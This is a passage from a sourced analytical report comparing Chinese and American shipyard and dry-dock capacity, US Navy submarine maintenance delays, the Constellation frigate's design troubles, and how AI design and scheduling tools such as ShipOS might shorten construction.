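The new halls soon increased output, as shown by the jump in nuclear submarine launches that IISS counted after 2020. They took about four years to become usable, but the yard had already been building nuclear submarines for 47 years when work on the halls began. Another country could build similar halls much faster than it could train workers for them.

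### How merchant orders help the navy

Funaiole and colleagues sorted the 307 Chinese yards active at some point in 2019–2024 by their ties to the military. Twelve yards, all owned by CSSC, are known to build warships. They also produced 17% of China's merchant tonnage, about three-quarters of it for foreign buyers. Between 2019 and 2023, four of these yards launched at least 39 warships, totaling more than 550,000 tons, along with 19 million gross tons of merchant ships.

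Merchant work reduces the navy's share of the cost of a dock, which costs money even when it is empty. Suppose a dock, its cranes and its permanent staff cost $100 million a year. If merchant ships use the dock for three-quarters of the year and pay their share, the navy covers only $25 million. Merchant work also keeps welders and crane operators employed between naval orders. At Jiangnan, the workshop halls that made parts of the carrier Fujian frequently produce merchant hulls as well, according to CSIS's *The Threat of China's Shipbuilding Empire*.

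China exported merchant ships worth $165 billion in 2019–2024. Funaiole and colleagues estimate CSSC's part at $66 billion or more, assuming that its share of export revenue matched its 40% share of output. Most of this revenue presumably went on steel, engines and wages. CSIS's *Murky Waters* cites the expansion at Changxing and Longxue as clear evidence that CSSC is reinvesting such income. The expansion shows that the group had money to spend, but the money could also have come from state loans and navy contracts, and CSSC's accounts give few details.

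The researchers have become more cautious in their claims, which now fit the evidence better. The 2025 study concluded that merchant revenue "effectively" subsidizes naval expansion. In July 2026, Funaiole told Congress that nobody can trace individual revenue streams through the state-owned industry, and that merchant income "likely" helps to cover shared fixed costs.

CSSC's accounts cast doubt on the ONI slide's figure of over 70% for the naval share of revenue. Defense brought in only 23% of CSSC's revenue in 2023, although the group builds nearly all of China's modern warships.

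CSSC can also move whole yards between merchant and naval owners. In 2016 a state group that is now part of CSSC transferred the assets of a large merchant yard in Qingdao to Wuchang Shipbuilding, which builds submarines.

Merchant and naval shipbuilding can share only some skills and facilities. Merchant ships have no missile cells, combat systems or naval radar, so building them gives workers little practice in installing this equipment. China has so far built nuclear submarines only at Huludao. The carrier now under construction at Dalian might bring nuclear work to a yard that also builds merchant ships, but *A New Supercarrier Emerges* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that its propulsion is still unclear.

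Security requirements also limit which yards can do sensitive naval work. State-owned yards outside CSSC lack the necessary infrastructure, cleared staff and security arrangements, and providing them would add to the cost. Even within CSSC, building naval and commercial ships in the same yard can make it less efficient, because they differ so much in design and construction. The ships also compete for space. Jiangnan had to clear the container ship from its dock before it could assemble the aircraft carrier Fujian there.

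### How many docks could hold a large warship

The best available count of China's carrier-sized dry docks is still the US Office of Naval Intelligence's figure of more than 50. The figure comes from a slide the office compiled from public sources. The slide does not list the docks or give a minimum size, so outsiders cannot check or update the count.

Analysts can measure individual docks from satellite images, with some error. CSIS measured the new dock at Hudong-Zhonghua at 650 meters long, while *Chinese Navy Expansion* provisionally estimated its length at "over 400 meters" from the visible retaining walls. Images also do not directly show how deep the water will be over the dock's entrance, and that depth limits how heavy a ship can float in.

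Many of the 50 docks are probably at yards that have never built a warship. For the twelve naval yards to hold all 50, they would need to average more than four carrier-sized docks each, and Jiangnan, one of the largest, had only four dry docks of any size in its commercial area in 2018. ONI's count is best read as an upper limit on how many docks China could use for large hulls, especially for emergency repairs. It is a poor guide to how many carriers China could build at once.

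The navy has also built its own docks, including one about 350 meters long at the Yulin base on Hainan, an island in the South China Sea. Defense News' *China boosting naval footprint at its southern tip, new satellite images suggest* dates the start of work to 2016. The South China Morning Post dates it to 2017 and reports that the dock became operational in 2022. Until then, carriers had generally gone to Dalian for major overhauls.

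### Construction, demand and learning

The projects with known dates took similar lengths of time. The first submarine halls at Huludao took about four years, and the dock at Yulin took five or six. A dock at Changxing took less than four, if the Type 076 was in the new dock. China built a huge industry in about a decade by running many such projects at once. It had cheap steel, subsidized land and, for most of that time, customers waiting for ships.

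When orders collapsed, much of this capacity went unused. Yards that opened during the boom were idle 74% of the time, compared with 56% for older yards, according to Barwick and colleagues. China spent much of the decade after 2008 finding work for existing docks, closing weak yards and merging others.

Barwick and her co-authors found no sign that the cost of building simple merchant ships fell as yards gained experience, probably because the technology was already mature. They could not test this for gas carriers and other complex ships, which Chinese yards had rarely built at the time. Those ships seem to have taken longer to master, since in January 2025 Chinese yards held over 80% of the world's orders for container ships but only 30% of those for liquefied gas carriers.

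Warships took longer still. Fujian took about eight years of visible construction. The first hull parts for the next carrier appeared in a dry dock at Dalian in early 2025, and workers assembled them into a recognizable hull in less than two years. That ship is far from finished, but its early progress shows how quickly an experienced yard can work once the dock is in place.

China spent years learning to design and manage complex ships, and AI could plausibly shorten that kind of learning. It would help less with a shortage of orders, which depends on money and policy. Excavation, concrete and steelwork took roughly four to six years per project even in China, which had plenty of builders and materials, and better ship designs would not have sped up that work.

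## American dry docks and how long new ones take

The United States is also building new dry docks, but for repairing ships. In August 2026 the Navy was building three new docks and modernizing four old ones, all at the four public shipyards, according to *Shipyard Infrastructure Optimization (SIOP) Across the Nation* (Cochran, 2026), a Navy briefing for contractors. Repair docks still affect the size of the usable fleet, because a submarine waiting for a dock cannot go to sea.

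### Docks at the private yards

Most private yards that build warships need a dry dock only briefly. Bath and Ingalls, for example, use one to launch destroyers. Electric Boat assembles submarines in large halls. Newport News is the main exception, because it assembles aircraft carriers in a graving dock. Other yards, including NASSCO in San Diego, Austal USA in Alabama and Fincantieri Marinette Marine in Wisconsin, build supply ships and smaller warships.

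More docks at these yards would not alone produce many more submarines. Late materials and a shortage of experienced workers are delaying new boats, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026), an audit of the attack submarine fleet.

Docks matter more to private companies that repair surface ships. In GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025), some of these companies said they often had more capacity than the Navy used. But a dock of the right size may not be free when a ship needs unplanned work. The Navy had not worked out how many docks it would need for repairs outside peacetime. Its workload forecasts also change from year to year, which discourages companies from paying for docks they would have to keep busy for decades.

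### Docks at the public yards

The table covers the public docks in the Navy's current plans. The Virginia class is the Navy's newest type of attack submarine, and Block V is a longer version of it. The Ford class is the Navy's newest type of aircraft carrier.

| Public shipyard | Existing docks | Work planned or under way |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Maine | Three submarine docks | An expansion of Dry Dock 1 will provide two more by fiscal year 2029 |
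| Norfolk, Virginia | Dry Dock 8 (about 1941) for carriers; Dry Dock 3 (about 1935) | More cooling in Dry Dock 8 for Ford-class carriers; a stronger structure and wider floor in Dry Dock 3 for Virginia-class submarines |
| Puget Sound, Washington | Dry Dock 6 (1960s) for older carriers; Dry Dock 4 (about 1940) for submarines; Dry Dock 3 | Earthquake protection in Dry Dock 4; a new carrier dock on the site of Dry Dock 3 |
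| Pearl Harbor, Hawaii | Four docks, two of which can take Block V submarines | Dry Dock 5, which will replace Dry Dock 3 and provide a third dock for Block V |

Only Portsmouth will end up with more docks. At Pearl Harbor and Puget Sound, each new dock replaces an old one that cannot hold the newest ships.

A dock long enough for a ship may still lack the power and cooling water to support it. A Ford-class carrier needs twice as much electrical capacity from shore as the older Nimitz class, at more than three times the voltage, and 76% more cooling water. Puget Sound is the only public yard on the West Coast that can dock a nuclear-powered carrier, and it cannot fully support a Ford, according to Kitsap Economic Development Alliance's *Multibillion-Dollar Navy Dry Dock Project Signals Major Investment in Kitsap County*. A Ford also could not reach a dock on the Atlantic coast through the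 Panama Canal, because its flight deck is about 78 meters wide and Cochran gives the canal's limit as 51 meters.

### What waiting for a dock costs

An attack submarine has only a few major overhauls in its life, and each should take 24 to 36 months. GAO found that the public yards finished about 11% of these overhauls on time in fiscal years 2016 to 2025. The average overhaul took 744 days in the first half of that decade and 809 in the second.

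An overhaul that runs late also keeps the next submarine waiting. Diana Maurer, a GAO director, described the result as "essentially a traffic jam" in Military Times' *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds* (2026). Over the ten years, submarines lost about 15,400 operational days: 8,906 waiting to enter a yard and 6,494 in overhauls that ran past their planned end. GAO estimates that crewing and supporting them during that time cost $3.4 billion.

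Submarines at the end of their service also need a dock, where workers remove the reactor fuel. The USS Pasadena stopped operating on January 1, 2025, and the Navy does not expect to bring it into Norfolk until November 15, 2028, a wait of 1,414 days. The submarine still has a full crew, and the Navy uses it for training. GAO estimates that the wait will cost more than $300 million.

The Navy projects that 15 more submarines will go idle before decommissioning in fiscal years 2026 to 2030, and GAO calculates that they will wait more than 14,000 days in total, at a cost of $3.1 billion. The main reasons are the age of the Los Angeles class, which includes Pasadena, and limits on the use of Puget Sound's docks because of earthquake risk. The expected cost is close to the price of the new dock at Pearl Harbor, which will open too late to prevent much of the waiting.

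The Navy reduced the time submarines spend waiting for overhaul before any of its three new docks had opened, from 1,518 days in fiscal year 2022 to 166 in 2025. A 2018 plan had called for more hiring, better training and moving some overhauls to private yards. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who directs the Navy's submarine programs, told Janes that the service was recovering lost days. But the plan was supposed to eliminate both the waiting and the overhaul backlog by the end of fiscal year 2023. Submarines due for decommissioning waited 1,260 days in 2025, the most in the decade. Overhauls at private yards also compete with new construction, because the only two that can do them, Electric Boat and Newport News, have new submarines to build.

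Faster overhauls would have the same effect as extra docks. The Navy has built digital models of its public yards and used them to test new layouts. It expects better buildings, equipment and layouts to shorten submarine overhauls by an average of 118 days, which would cut the recent average of 809 days to 691. If a submarine occupied its dock throughout its overhaul, six docks could then handle as many overhauls as seven do now. The program's formal targets for submarines range from an 8% to a 15% reduction in time, and 118 days is near the top of that range. The yards have yet to achieve most of this saving, because it depends on unfinished facilities.

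The Navy values each day saved at $800,000, Cochran told contractors at an event described in *Making History Together* (Surmeier, 2026). GAO's figure is $219,700 for a Los Angeles-class submarine and $237,080 for a Virginia-class one. GAO counts only the cost of operating and supporting the submarine, while the Navy presents its number as the value of having a submarine at sea. A project that looks worthwhile at the Navy's figure may not pay for itself at GAO's.

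### A 20-year program without a total cost

The Navy set up the Shipyard Infrastructure Optimization Program in May 2018 to rebuild the docks, workshops and equipment of its four public yards. It first projected a cost of $21 billion over 20 years, according to *Program Management Office 555 (SIOP)* from the Naval Facilities Engineering Systems Command (NAVFAC), which manages the Navy's construction projects.

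By May 2022 the Navy's estimates for the dry docks had grown by over 400% since 2018, according to a GAO report quoted in Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Navy SIOP Dry Dock Costs Increased Over 400 Percent*. A year later, GAO reported that the Navy still had no full estimate of the program's cost and schedule and did not expect one before fiscal year 2025. NAVFAC now says the program will cost more than $21 billion but gives no new figure. It blames the pandemic's effect on prices, the continuing decay of the old yards, and plans for rearranging workshops, which were unfinished at the time of the first estimate.

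By August 2026 the program had completed 59 building projects worth $1.8 billion and had another 49, worth $7 billion, under construction. With $1.6 billion of equipment delivered or on order, the total is about $10.4 billion, or half the original budget after eight of the 20 years. The total excludes the main construction of the new carrier dock at Puget Sound, which may cost almost as much.

### Dry Dock 5 before construction

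Dry Dock 5, the program's first new dock at Pearl Harbor, will be 198 meters long and 30 meters wide, according to Building Industry Hawaii's *Navy Advances Massive Pearl Harbor Modernization*.

The Navy expected to spend $3–4 billion and finish the dock in 2028 when it was still drafting the environmental impact statement, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. It awarded the $2.84 billion construction contract in March 2023 as part of a $3.4 billion project, according to DVIDS (2025), the US military's news and image service. That total is within the earlier estimate, so the biggest errors in the program's budget seem to date from before engineers had studied the sites in detail.

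Almost five years passed between the start of the program and this contract. AI could save the most time here, because much of the work is drawings, calculations and documents. The design for the Puget Sound dock already includes 6,400 drawing sheets and 130 digital building models. NAVFAC has sponsored a prize for AI tools that help with building design and cost control, according to its *Delivering the foundation of fleet readiness*.

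Software could also save time on permits. The Navy published a draft environmental statement for the Puget Sound dock on July 18, 2025, and took public comments until September 3. It planned to release the final version a year later and decide at the end of October 2026. By late August it was still working through the comments and expected to decide in the fall or winter. Software could sort the comments and draft replies within days, but officials would still have to check the replies, and a serious objection might require a new survey of the harbor.

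Other early steps depend less on paperwork. Contractors want soil samples drilled before they set a price, and Congress has to provide the money. The Navy's briefing lists ways to go faster without AI, such as ending federal environmental permits for military construction and accepting a shorter service life for what it builds. The designers of Dry Dock 5 planned for a service life of 150 years, according to Hawaii Public Radio (2024).

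### Building Dry Dock 5

The Navy marked the start of construction on August 19, 2023, according to NAVSEA. Crews dredged the harbor floor, prepared a work area on the nearby Waipio Peninsula and built a temporary bridge to carry people and equipment. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that crews began driving foundation piles in February 2024 and that the Navy then expected to finish by early 2028.

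The next task was to build a steel wall around the site, which the Navy expected to take a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Crews drive one section of a pile into the ground, weld another on top and continue until the pile is deep enough. Some of the piles are more than two meters across and reach 46 meters down. More machines could speed up this work if they did not get in each other's way. By late June 2026, crews had also installed 893 of the 1,305 piles for the crane rails, according to *Dry Dock 5 Construction Progress* (Felipe, 2026). They drove 580 in 2025, and at that rate the remaining 412 would take more than eight months.

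The contractors saved time by casting the dry dock's floor on land in nine concrete units weighing up to 4,600 tons each. They then moved the units by barge and lowered them to a depth of about 18 meters. Shipyards use the same idea when they build ships in blocks. Eight units were in place by the end of 2025, according to DVIDS's *2025 Year in Review for the OICC PHNSY Team* (2026).

Divers then helped join the units to the surrounding foundation with concrete poured underwater through pipes. *Working Where Others Cannot* (Felipe, 2026) describes how Navy divers who cleaned the walls and removed sediment often worked in confined spaces where they could see nothing and had to feel their way. Robots with good sonar and touch sensors could help because they would not have to limit their time at depth. But they would have to work reliably among steel bars and loose mud, and the concrete would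 still need time to harden. Engineers commonly judge its strength after 28 days, though it can carry some load sooner.

Construction speed also depends on supplies. Oahu has six permanent concrete-mixing plants, and the project has added two of its own, according to NAVFAC's *Officer in Charge of Construction Pearl Harbor Naval Shipyard* (2026). Crews already work at night. NAVFAC describes sailors helping to supervise overnight shifts from March to July 2026, so the schedule already includes some of the time savings that round-the-clock work could bring.

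In October 2026, contractors were preparing to pump the water out of the enclosure at Pearl Harbor's Dry Dock 5. Captain Chris Coggins, who runs the Navy's construction office there, calls these preparations the "most important and dangerous part of the project" in The Vanguard USA's *Pearl Harbor’s Virginia-class Dry Dock 5 nears dewatering*. Once the water is out, workers will build the permanent walls about 18 meters below the surrounding water level. They cannot start until crews have finished and inspected the outer wall, no matter how many robots are available. Better sensors and models could give earlier warning of a leak or a moving wall, which might prevent a long delay.

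The daily workforce will grow from about 350 to more than 1,000 in the next phase. Besides the walls, workers have to build pump stations, a water treatment system, an electrical substation and ten supporting buildings. They can do much of this work in parallel, so planning software and construction robots can help more here than during the underwater work.

The last step is to test and certify the dock. The Navy requires docks for nuclear ships to withstand earthquakes and flooding and to supply the power and cooling the ships need. The systems listed for the Puget Sound dock include a closed cooling circuit with seawater as a backup, pure water, compressed air and fire protection. AI could prepare and check the certification records, but engineers would still have to run the pumps, gate and power supply together and repair whatever failed.

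The Pearl Harbor project went from 26% to 47% complete during 2025. At that rate, the remaining 53% would take another two and a half years, until about mid-2028, though extra workers or problems in the next phase could change that. In August 2026 the Navy told contractors that Portsmouth's new docks were on schedule, but did not say the same of Pearl Harbor's. It had also received a request from the contractors for an adjustment, which generally means more money or time. The Navy now values the construction work at $3.07 billion, 8% more than the original contract.

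If the dock opens in early 2028, almost ten years will have passed since the program began. The first 58 months went to planning, design, permits and contracting, the next 11 to preparing to drive piles, and the last four years or so to the main construction. If AI and faster decisions had halved the time before the first pile was driven, the dock would have opened almost three years earlier. The main construction would still have taken about four years, which is close to what the docks and submarine halls in China took.

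### A carrier dock inside a working shipyard

The new dock at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in Bremerton will take much longer. It will be about 369 meters long and 64 meters wide and contain 625,000 cubic meters of concrete.

Stars and Stripes (2026) describes the Bremerton dry dock as part of a potential $30 billion project. That figure is the maximum value of a group of contracts that can also cover other work on the region's waterfront, according to ENR's *Navy Maps Out Four Packages for Planned $10B Bremerton Dry Dock Rebuild*. The official estimate for the dock and its surroundings is $7–10 billion. But the four work packages ENR lists add up to $9.2–12.3 billion, so the low end of the official estimate already looks out of date.

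The Navy's provisional schedule begins with leasing offices and moving people in fiscal year 2025. Contractors are to build replacement workshops and a new pier from 2027, demolish two old piers and start dredging in 2028, and begin the temporary enclosure in 2029. They are due to demolish the old Dry Dock 3 in 2032 and start on the new dock's structure in 2033. The Navy expects to finish in 2038, 13 years after the first preparations.

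ENR reports that the target is to finish construction in less than eight years. If the Navy awards the first major package in mid-2028, as it could, meeting that target would mean finishing by mid-2036, at least a year earlier than the provisional schedule.

The new dock that CSIS measured on Changxing Island has about 2.6 times the floor area. If it was the dock that held the Type 076 in 2024, it took less than four years to build. China built it on open ground as part of a new yard. Bremerton has to keep repairing nuclear ships during construction, and 1,355 of its 15,000 workers have to move before it starts. Commander John Daly, who will help run the construction office, compared the work to "renovating our house while we live in it."

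Better scheduling can help with this sort of problem. At Portsmouth, the Navy changed the order of some construction steps and gained 45 days of availability for the next two submarines due for refueling. Software might find more such savings, but 45 days is a small part of a 13-year project. The Navy could save much more time by building on an empty site, but it would have to provide workshops, security and thousands of skilled workers there.

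### Faster ways to add capacity

Repairing an old dock is cheaper than building a new one. In December 2025, the Navy awarded a $442 million contract to modernize Norfolk's 91-year-old Dry Dock 3, about one-seventh of what construction at Pearl Harbor costs. In Bremerton, contractors finished strengthening Dry Dock 4 against earthquakes in 2026, five months early. Surmeier puts the cost of that job at $500 million. However, a yard usually loses the use of a dock during the work. After an earlier round of earthquake work, the Navy reopened docks in Washington state in April, May and June 2023 (Eckstein, 2023, *US Navy to reopen Puget Sound dry docks after seismic retrofit*).

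The Navy could also free dry docks for submarines returning to service by removing the fuel from retired submarines at a pier. Navy officials told GAO that this would not be cost-effective for the Los Angeles class, but they could not produce a detailed analysis. They said floating docks were another possibility that needed more technical study. With 14,000 days of waiting ahead, studying both options could be more useful than a faster design for a dock that will open in the 2030s.

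Floating docks are easier to use for ships without reactors. A shipyard can order one from elsewhere while it prepares the moorings. A ship lift does a similar job, using winches to lower and raise a platform that carries the ship. Both work well when ships are assembled on land at ground level. To build more ships at once, the yard then has to add building positions on shore, which need strong ground, cranes and workshops but, unlike a dry dock, no gate to hold back the sea.

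A yard that uses its docks for one shift a day could in principle do much more work in them by adding shifts, with almost no new construction. The Danish builders of Emma Maersk worked three shifts a day. American yards lack the experienced workers to add shifts widely, and a second shift of trainees would not double output.

Reopening a closed yard with a sound dock and deep water could take less time than building a new one, as Hengli's takeover of the STX yard in Dalian suggests. New commercial yards need not take a decade to build. The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American construction company Kiewit plan to start building one on the Gulf Coast in 2027 and bring it into full operation in 2029, according to The Waterways Journal's *HD Hyundai, Kiewit Plan New Joint Gulf Coast Shipyard* (2026). The 2029 date is a target, and construction had not begun when the companies announced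 the project.

American companies built slipways for cargo ships within months in 1941 and 1942, but a slipway is much simpler than a dock and only has to support a hull until the launch. A nuclear-rated dock has to keep a submarine safe for two years or more, with cooling and power that still work after an earthquake. The Navy also built docks quickly in wartime. One of them, Pearl Harbor's Dry Dock 3, dates from 1942 and has been useful for more than 80 years, although it is too small and its floor is too weak for a Virginia-class submarine. In an emergency, the Navy might reasonably accept a shorter-lived new dock if it could have one sooner.

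### Years needed for each kind of capacity

The ranges for extra shifts, old docks, floating docks, ship lifts and reopened yards are rough estimates based on how much construction each involves. The other ranges are based on the American and Chinese projects described above. All of them depend on money being available and the yard being able to find workers.

| New capacity | Likely time | Main limit |
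|---|---|---|
| Extra shifts at an existing yard | Under 1 year | Trained workers |
| Second-hand floating dock | 1–2 years | Finding a suitable dock, moorings, certification |
| Strengthening or modernizing an old dock | 1–3 years | Taking the dock out of use |
| Reopened yard with a usable dock | 1–3 years | Repairs, workers, suppliers |
| New floating dock or ship lift with building positions on land | 2–4 years | Steelwork, ground preparation, cranes |
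| New commercial yard | 2–6 years | Site, dock and workshops |
| New halls at an existing submarine yard | About 4 years | Construction, then trained workers |
| New dock for repairing nuclear submarines | 4–5 years of construction, about 10 in total | Planning and permits, then underwater work |
| New dock for nuclear-powered carriers in a working yard | 8–11 years of construction, about 13 in total | Moving existing work out of the way |

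## Why American warships take nine years, and what AI design and planning tools can save

American yards now take nine years to build a destroyer and ten to build an attack submarine, up from about five and six before 2010. These figures, which Labs gave to two House subcommittees in April 2026, measure the time from the year Congress authorizes a ship to its delivery.

| Type of ship | Years for ships built before 2010 | Years now | Now ÷ before |
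|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Attack submarines | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Destroyers | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Amphibious assault ships | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Supply ships | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Delay, unlike build time, is the gap between the delivery date in a ship's contract and the date the Navy now expects to receive it. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), GAO's testimony to the same hearing, reports delays of 22 to 58 months for Flight III destroyers, up from 8 to 33 months a year earlier. Some contract dates may have been too optimistic from the start, so the longer build times are better evidence that the yards have slowed down.

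Virginia-class submarines are running an average of four years behind their original dates. The yards finish about 1.1 a year, while the Navy has usually ordered two. In July 2026 the Navy ordered five ballistic missile submarines of the new Columbia class and nine more Virginia-class boats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Awards $76.6B in Contracts to GDEB, HII for Submarine Construction Work*. Those nine cover fiscal years 2025 to 2029, or 1.8 a year, so the backlog will keep growing unless production rises by more than 60%.

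### Where the extra years come from

Labs attributes the delays to unfinished designs, changes the Navy requests after construction begins, the pandemic, and a shortage of experienced workers, which he thinks probably matters most. Late parts add to the problem. He does not divide the extra four years among these causes, and doing so would be hard because one often leads to another.

Suppose a valve arrives two months late. The yard can wait for it, or keep building and install it once the block is part of the ship. By the 1-3-8 rule, a job that would have taken one hour in the workshop takes eight at that stage. The extra hours occupy pipefitters needed on the next ship, so that ship falls behind too. A manager might blame the second delay on a shortage of workers, even though the late valve caused it.

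Unfinished designs mainly hurt the first ships of a new class. They cannot explain most of the delay to destroyers, since the destroyer Ted Stevens was the 78th ship of its class. Labs finds the delays to destroyers and Virginia-class submarines especially worrying because both programs are long established and used to deliver ships much faster.

Late changes can still slow an established class. Workers need fewer hours when they repeat the same job on one ship after another, and each design change reduces that saving. Rework is worse, because the yard pays for the same job at least twice. The Coast Guard's offshore patrol cutter had both an unstable design and an inexperienced builder. Oakley reports that the resulting rework contributed to the first ship's delay of more than five years.

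The destroyer Ted Stevens took almost 69 months, or less than six years, from first steel to delivery. If that is typical, more than three of the nine years pass before the yard cuts any steel. Part of that time goes to planning and purchasing, which software can speed up. The rest is spent waiting for suppliers to make large equipment or for an earlier ship to move out of the way.

### The Constellation frigate

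The Constellation-class frigate is the clearest recent example of a design problem. The Navy began the program in 2017 to get a small warship more useful than the littoral combat ship. In 2020 it gave the contract to Fincantieri Marinette Marine in Wisconsin, whose Italian parent company already built the FREMM, a Franco-Italian frigate. According to GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024), the Navy planned to buy up to 20 ships for more than $22 billion and expected that starting from an existing design would reduce the risk.

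It then changed most of that design. The Navy lengthened the ship by over 23 feet (7 meters), redesigned the topside, altered the hull plating and several of the systems that run through the ship, and developed new machinery controls, a spokesperson told Naval Technology. El Español's *Italia busca revancha para sus fragatas FREMM en el nuevo programa naval* (2026) reports that there were more than 500 requirements, on matters such as blast resistance and American combat systems, and that only about 15% of the design was still common to both ships.

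One change to a warship tends to force others. A stronger bulkhead adds weight, which affects stability and speed. A longer hull shifts the points where pipes and cables pass from one compartment to the next. Designers have to settle those routes during functional design, before anyone can draw the compartments in detail. The frigate grew from 7,300 tons to more than 7,800 as the Navy refined it.

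Construction began in August 2022, before the functional design was complete. The same spokesperson said the Secretary of the Navy approved the start based on progress figures that overstated the design's stability. gCaptain's *Navy Frigate and Coast Guard Polar Icebreaker Face Similar Design Challenges* reported that many of the ship's modules still lacked a complete design more than a year after construction began.

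The builder made little progress because the drawings kept changing. GAO found that construction had "effectively stalled" more than 18 months after it began, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The cost of the first four ships had already risen by nearly $310 million. The Navy attributed the increase to inflation and the cost of materials and labor, but these do not explain why work stalled.

By September 2025, more than three years after construction started, the functional design was 87% complete. The Navy had committed to six ships, worth over $3.4 billion, before finishing either the basic or the functional design. In November it ended work on four of them. The other two are still under construction, and in April 2026 officials told GAO they were assessing what capability, if any, the ships would provide. Labs expects the first to join the fleet in 2029 at the earliest, three years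 later than planned.

George Moutafis, who took over Fincantieri's American business in July 2025, blames the Navy's constant requests for changes. Two years after work formally began, he said, the first ship was only 10% complete and its drawings were still being revised (Scenari Economici, *Il classe Constellation*). Moutafis has an interest in blaming the Navy, because his company is trying to sell it a newer version of the FREMM (Trevithick 2026, *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate*). But the Navy's own program manager, Captain Andy Gold, partly agreed with him, saying that some of the delay came from a failure to understand how complex it would be to adapt the existing ship to Navy specifications (Defense Daily, *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*).

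AI could have helped a great deal in the first two years. A program that could calculate the combined effect of 500 requirements in a few weeks might have shown in 2020 that little of the FREMM design would remain. The Navy could then have dropped some requirements, chosen another ship or allowed more time. Faster engineering might also have completed the functional design before August 2022, if suppliers had sent their data and the Navy had stopped changing its requirements.

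Faster design saves less time once construction has begun. Moving a bulkhead in the design software takes seconds, but moving one that has already been built takes welders days or weeks. Faster redesign might even lead a navy to request more changes.

The basic remedy, finishing a ship's design before building it, does not require AI. GAO has recommended this to the Navy since 2009. Over the past decade, the Navy and Coast Guard have left 23 of GAO's ship design recommendations unimplemented, or 70% of the total. The Department of Homeland Security approved construction of the Coast Guard's new heavy icebreaker before its design was finished, which contributed to a nine-year delay. Officials could also disregard this advice if it came from AI software.

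The Navy now seems more willing to stop changing designs. Under one new arrangement, a construction manager acts as an intermediary between the Navy and the shipyard, and gives the yard a finished design that nobody is supposed to change. Moutafis supports this approach.

### What AI design and planning tools do

Shipyards have used computers for drawing and planning for decades. Newer tools can propose a design or a schedule as well as record one.

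Engineers give a design program the speed, range and equipment they want, along with limits on size and cost. The program varies the hull and layout, estimates each version's weight, stability and drag, and keeps the better ones. It can compare thousands of versions in the time a team would need for a few. The quick estimates contain errors, so engineers have to check the chosen design with slower simulations and physical tests. Language models can help by checking the drawings against thousands of pages of requirements and pointing out conflicts.

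Routing pipes and cables suits a computer well because the rules are fairly clear. The program divides a compartment into small cells and marks the ones that structure and machinery already occupy. It then searches for the cheapest path through the rest, using a formula such as

cost of a route = length + penalty × number of bends.

If each bend takes as much work as one meter of pipe, a 12-meter route with two bends takes as much work as 14 meters of straight pipe. A 10-meter route with six bends takes as much as 16, so the longer route is better. A real routing program also has to leave room for insulation, for hot pipes to expand and for a sailor to reach every valve. Routing still has to wait for suppliers' data on each machine.

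Scheduling programs work with a list of jobs, the time each takes, and the workers, space and parts it needs. The length of the schedule depends on the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order. If a pump arrives in week 20 and takes four weeks to install and test, the compartment cannot be ready before week 24, even if software finds a quicker way to paint it. But the program can reassign the painters and electricians to other compartments in the meantime.

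Software can also catch parts shortages before they stop work. It compares each job's materials list with purchase orders and delivery dates, then shows planners which jobs will be missing parts when they are due to start. The warning doesn't speed up delivery, but it gives the yard time to borrow a part from a later ship or change the order of work.

The Navy plans to use all these methods. In February 2026, Secretary John Phelan spoke of building the future fleet with AI-enabled tools for design and scheduling (FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026)). In November, NAVSEA was asking companies how what it calls "Super Intelligence" could help design SSN(X), the next attack submarine (Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X) attack*). The Navy does not expect to buy the first boat until 2040. Even if AI completed the design in 2030, the Navy would have to bring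 forward the funding and find room in the yards to build the submarine any sooner.

### ShipOS and its results so far

The Navy is spending $448 million on ShipOS, its best-known AI planning project, which it announced with the software company Palantir on December 9, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Navy Turns to Palantir in Push to Speed Shipbuilding* (2025) calls the purchase a bet that Palantir's software can better expose supply chain problems.

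Shipyards and suppliers keep their records in separate purchasing systems, old databases, spreadsheets and emails. ShipOS collects these records in one place and helps find bottlenecks. Palantir's Matthew Babin said in DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) that a manager can see how far each submarine has progressed, which supplies are late and what might speed up a particular stage. The system will serve the two submarine builders and three public shipyards, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025).

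The results come from two trials, both of which the Navy reported in U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025):

| Yard | Task | Before | With ShipOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Boat | Planning a submarine schedule | 160 hours of manual work | Under 10 minutes |
| Portsmouth Naval Shipyard | Reviewing materials | Weeks | Under 1 hour |

Officials treated these results as a reason to go ahead with the full investment, according to *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). The Navy does not explain in its announcement how the savings were measured, how often the yards repeated the tasks or whether the new schedules were more accurate than the old ones. Portsmouth repairs submarines rather than building them, so its result is not direct evidence about construction.

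The 160 hours are about four weeks of work for one planner, which is a small amount in a shipyard. Even if Electric Boat saved that much every week on each of 20 submarines, the total would be about 166,000 hours a year, or about 0.6% of the nearly 29 million hours spent on submarine construction in 2026.

The software could save far more by letting yards replan more often. If a new schedule takes ten minutes instead of four weeks of someone's time, planners can make one every morning, account for late deliveries, and send workers to the jobs that are ready. How much this saves depends on how many hours workers now lose to missing parts and work done in the wrong order, which the trial results do not show.

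The contract should eventually provide better evidence. It runs for two years, and much of Palantir's payment depends on results. Officials gave the example of cutting a valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025). Getting a valve two months sooner can bring work forward if the submarine is waiting for it. After the two years, the Navy wants shipbuilders and suppliers to pay for the software themselves. "We have to prove the value," said Mike Gallagher, who runs Palantir's defense business. If companies choose to pay, that will be stronger evidence than a trial that the buyer and seller reported themselves.

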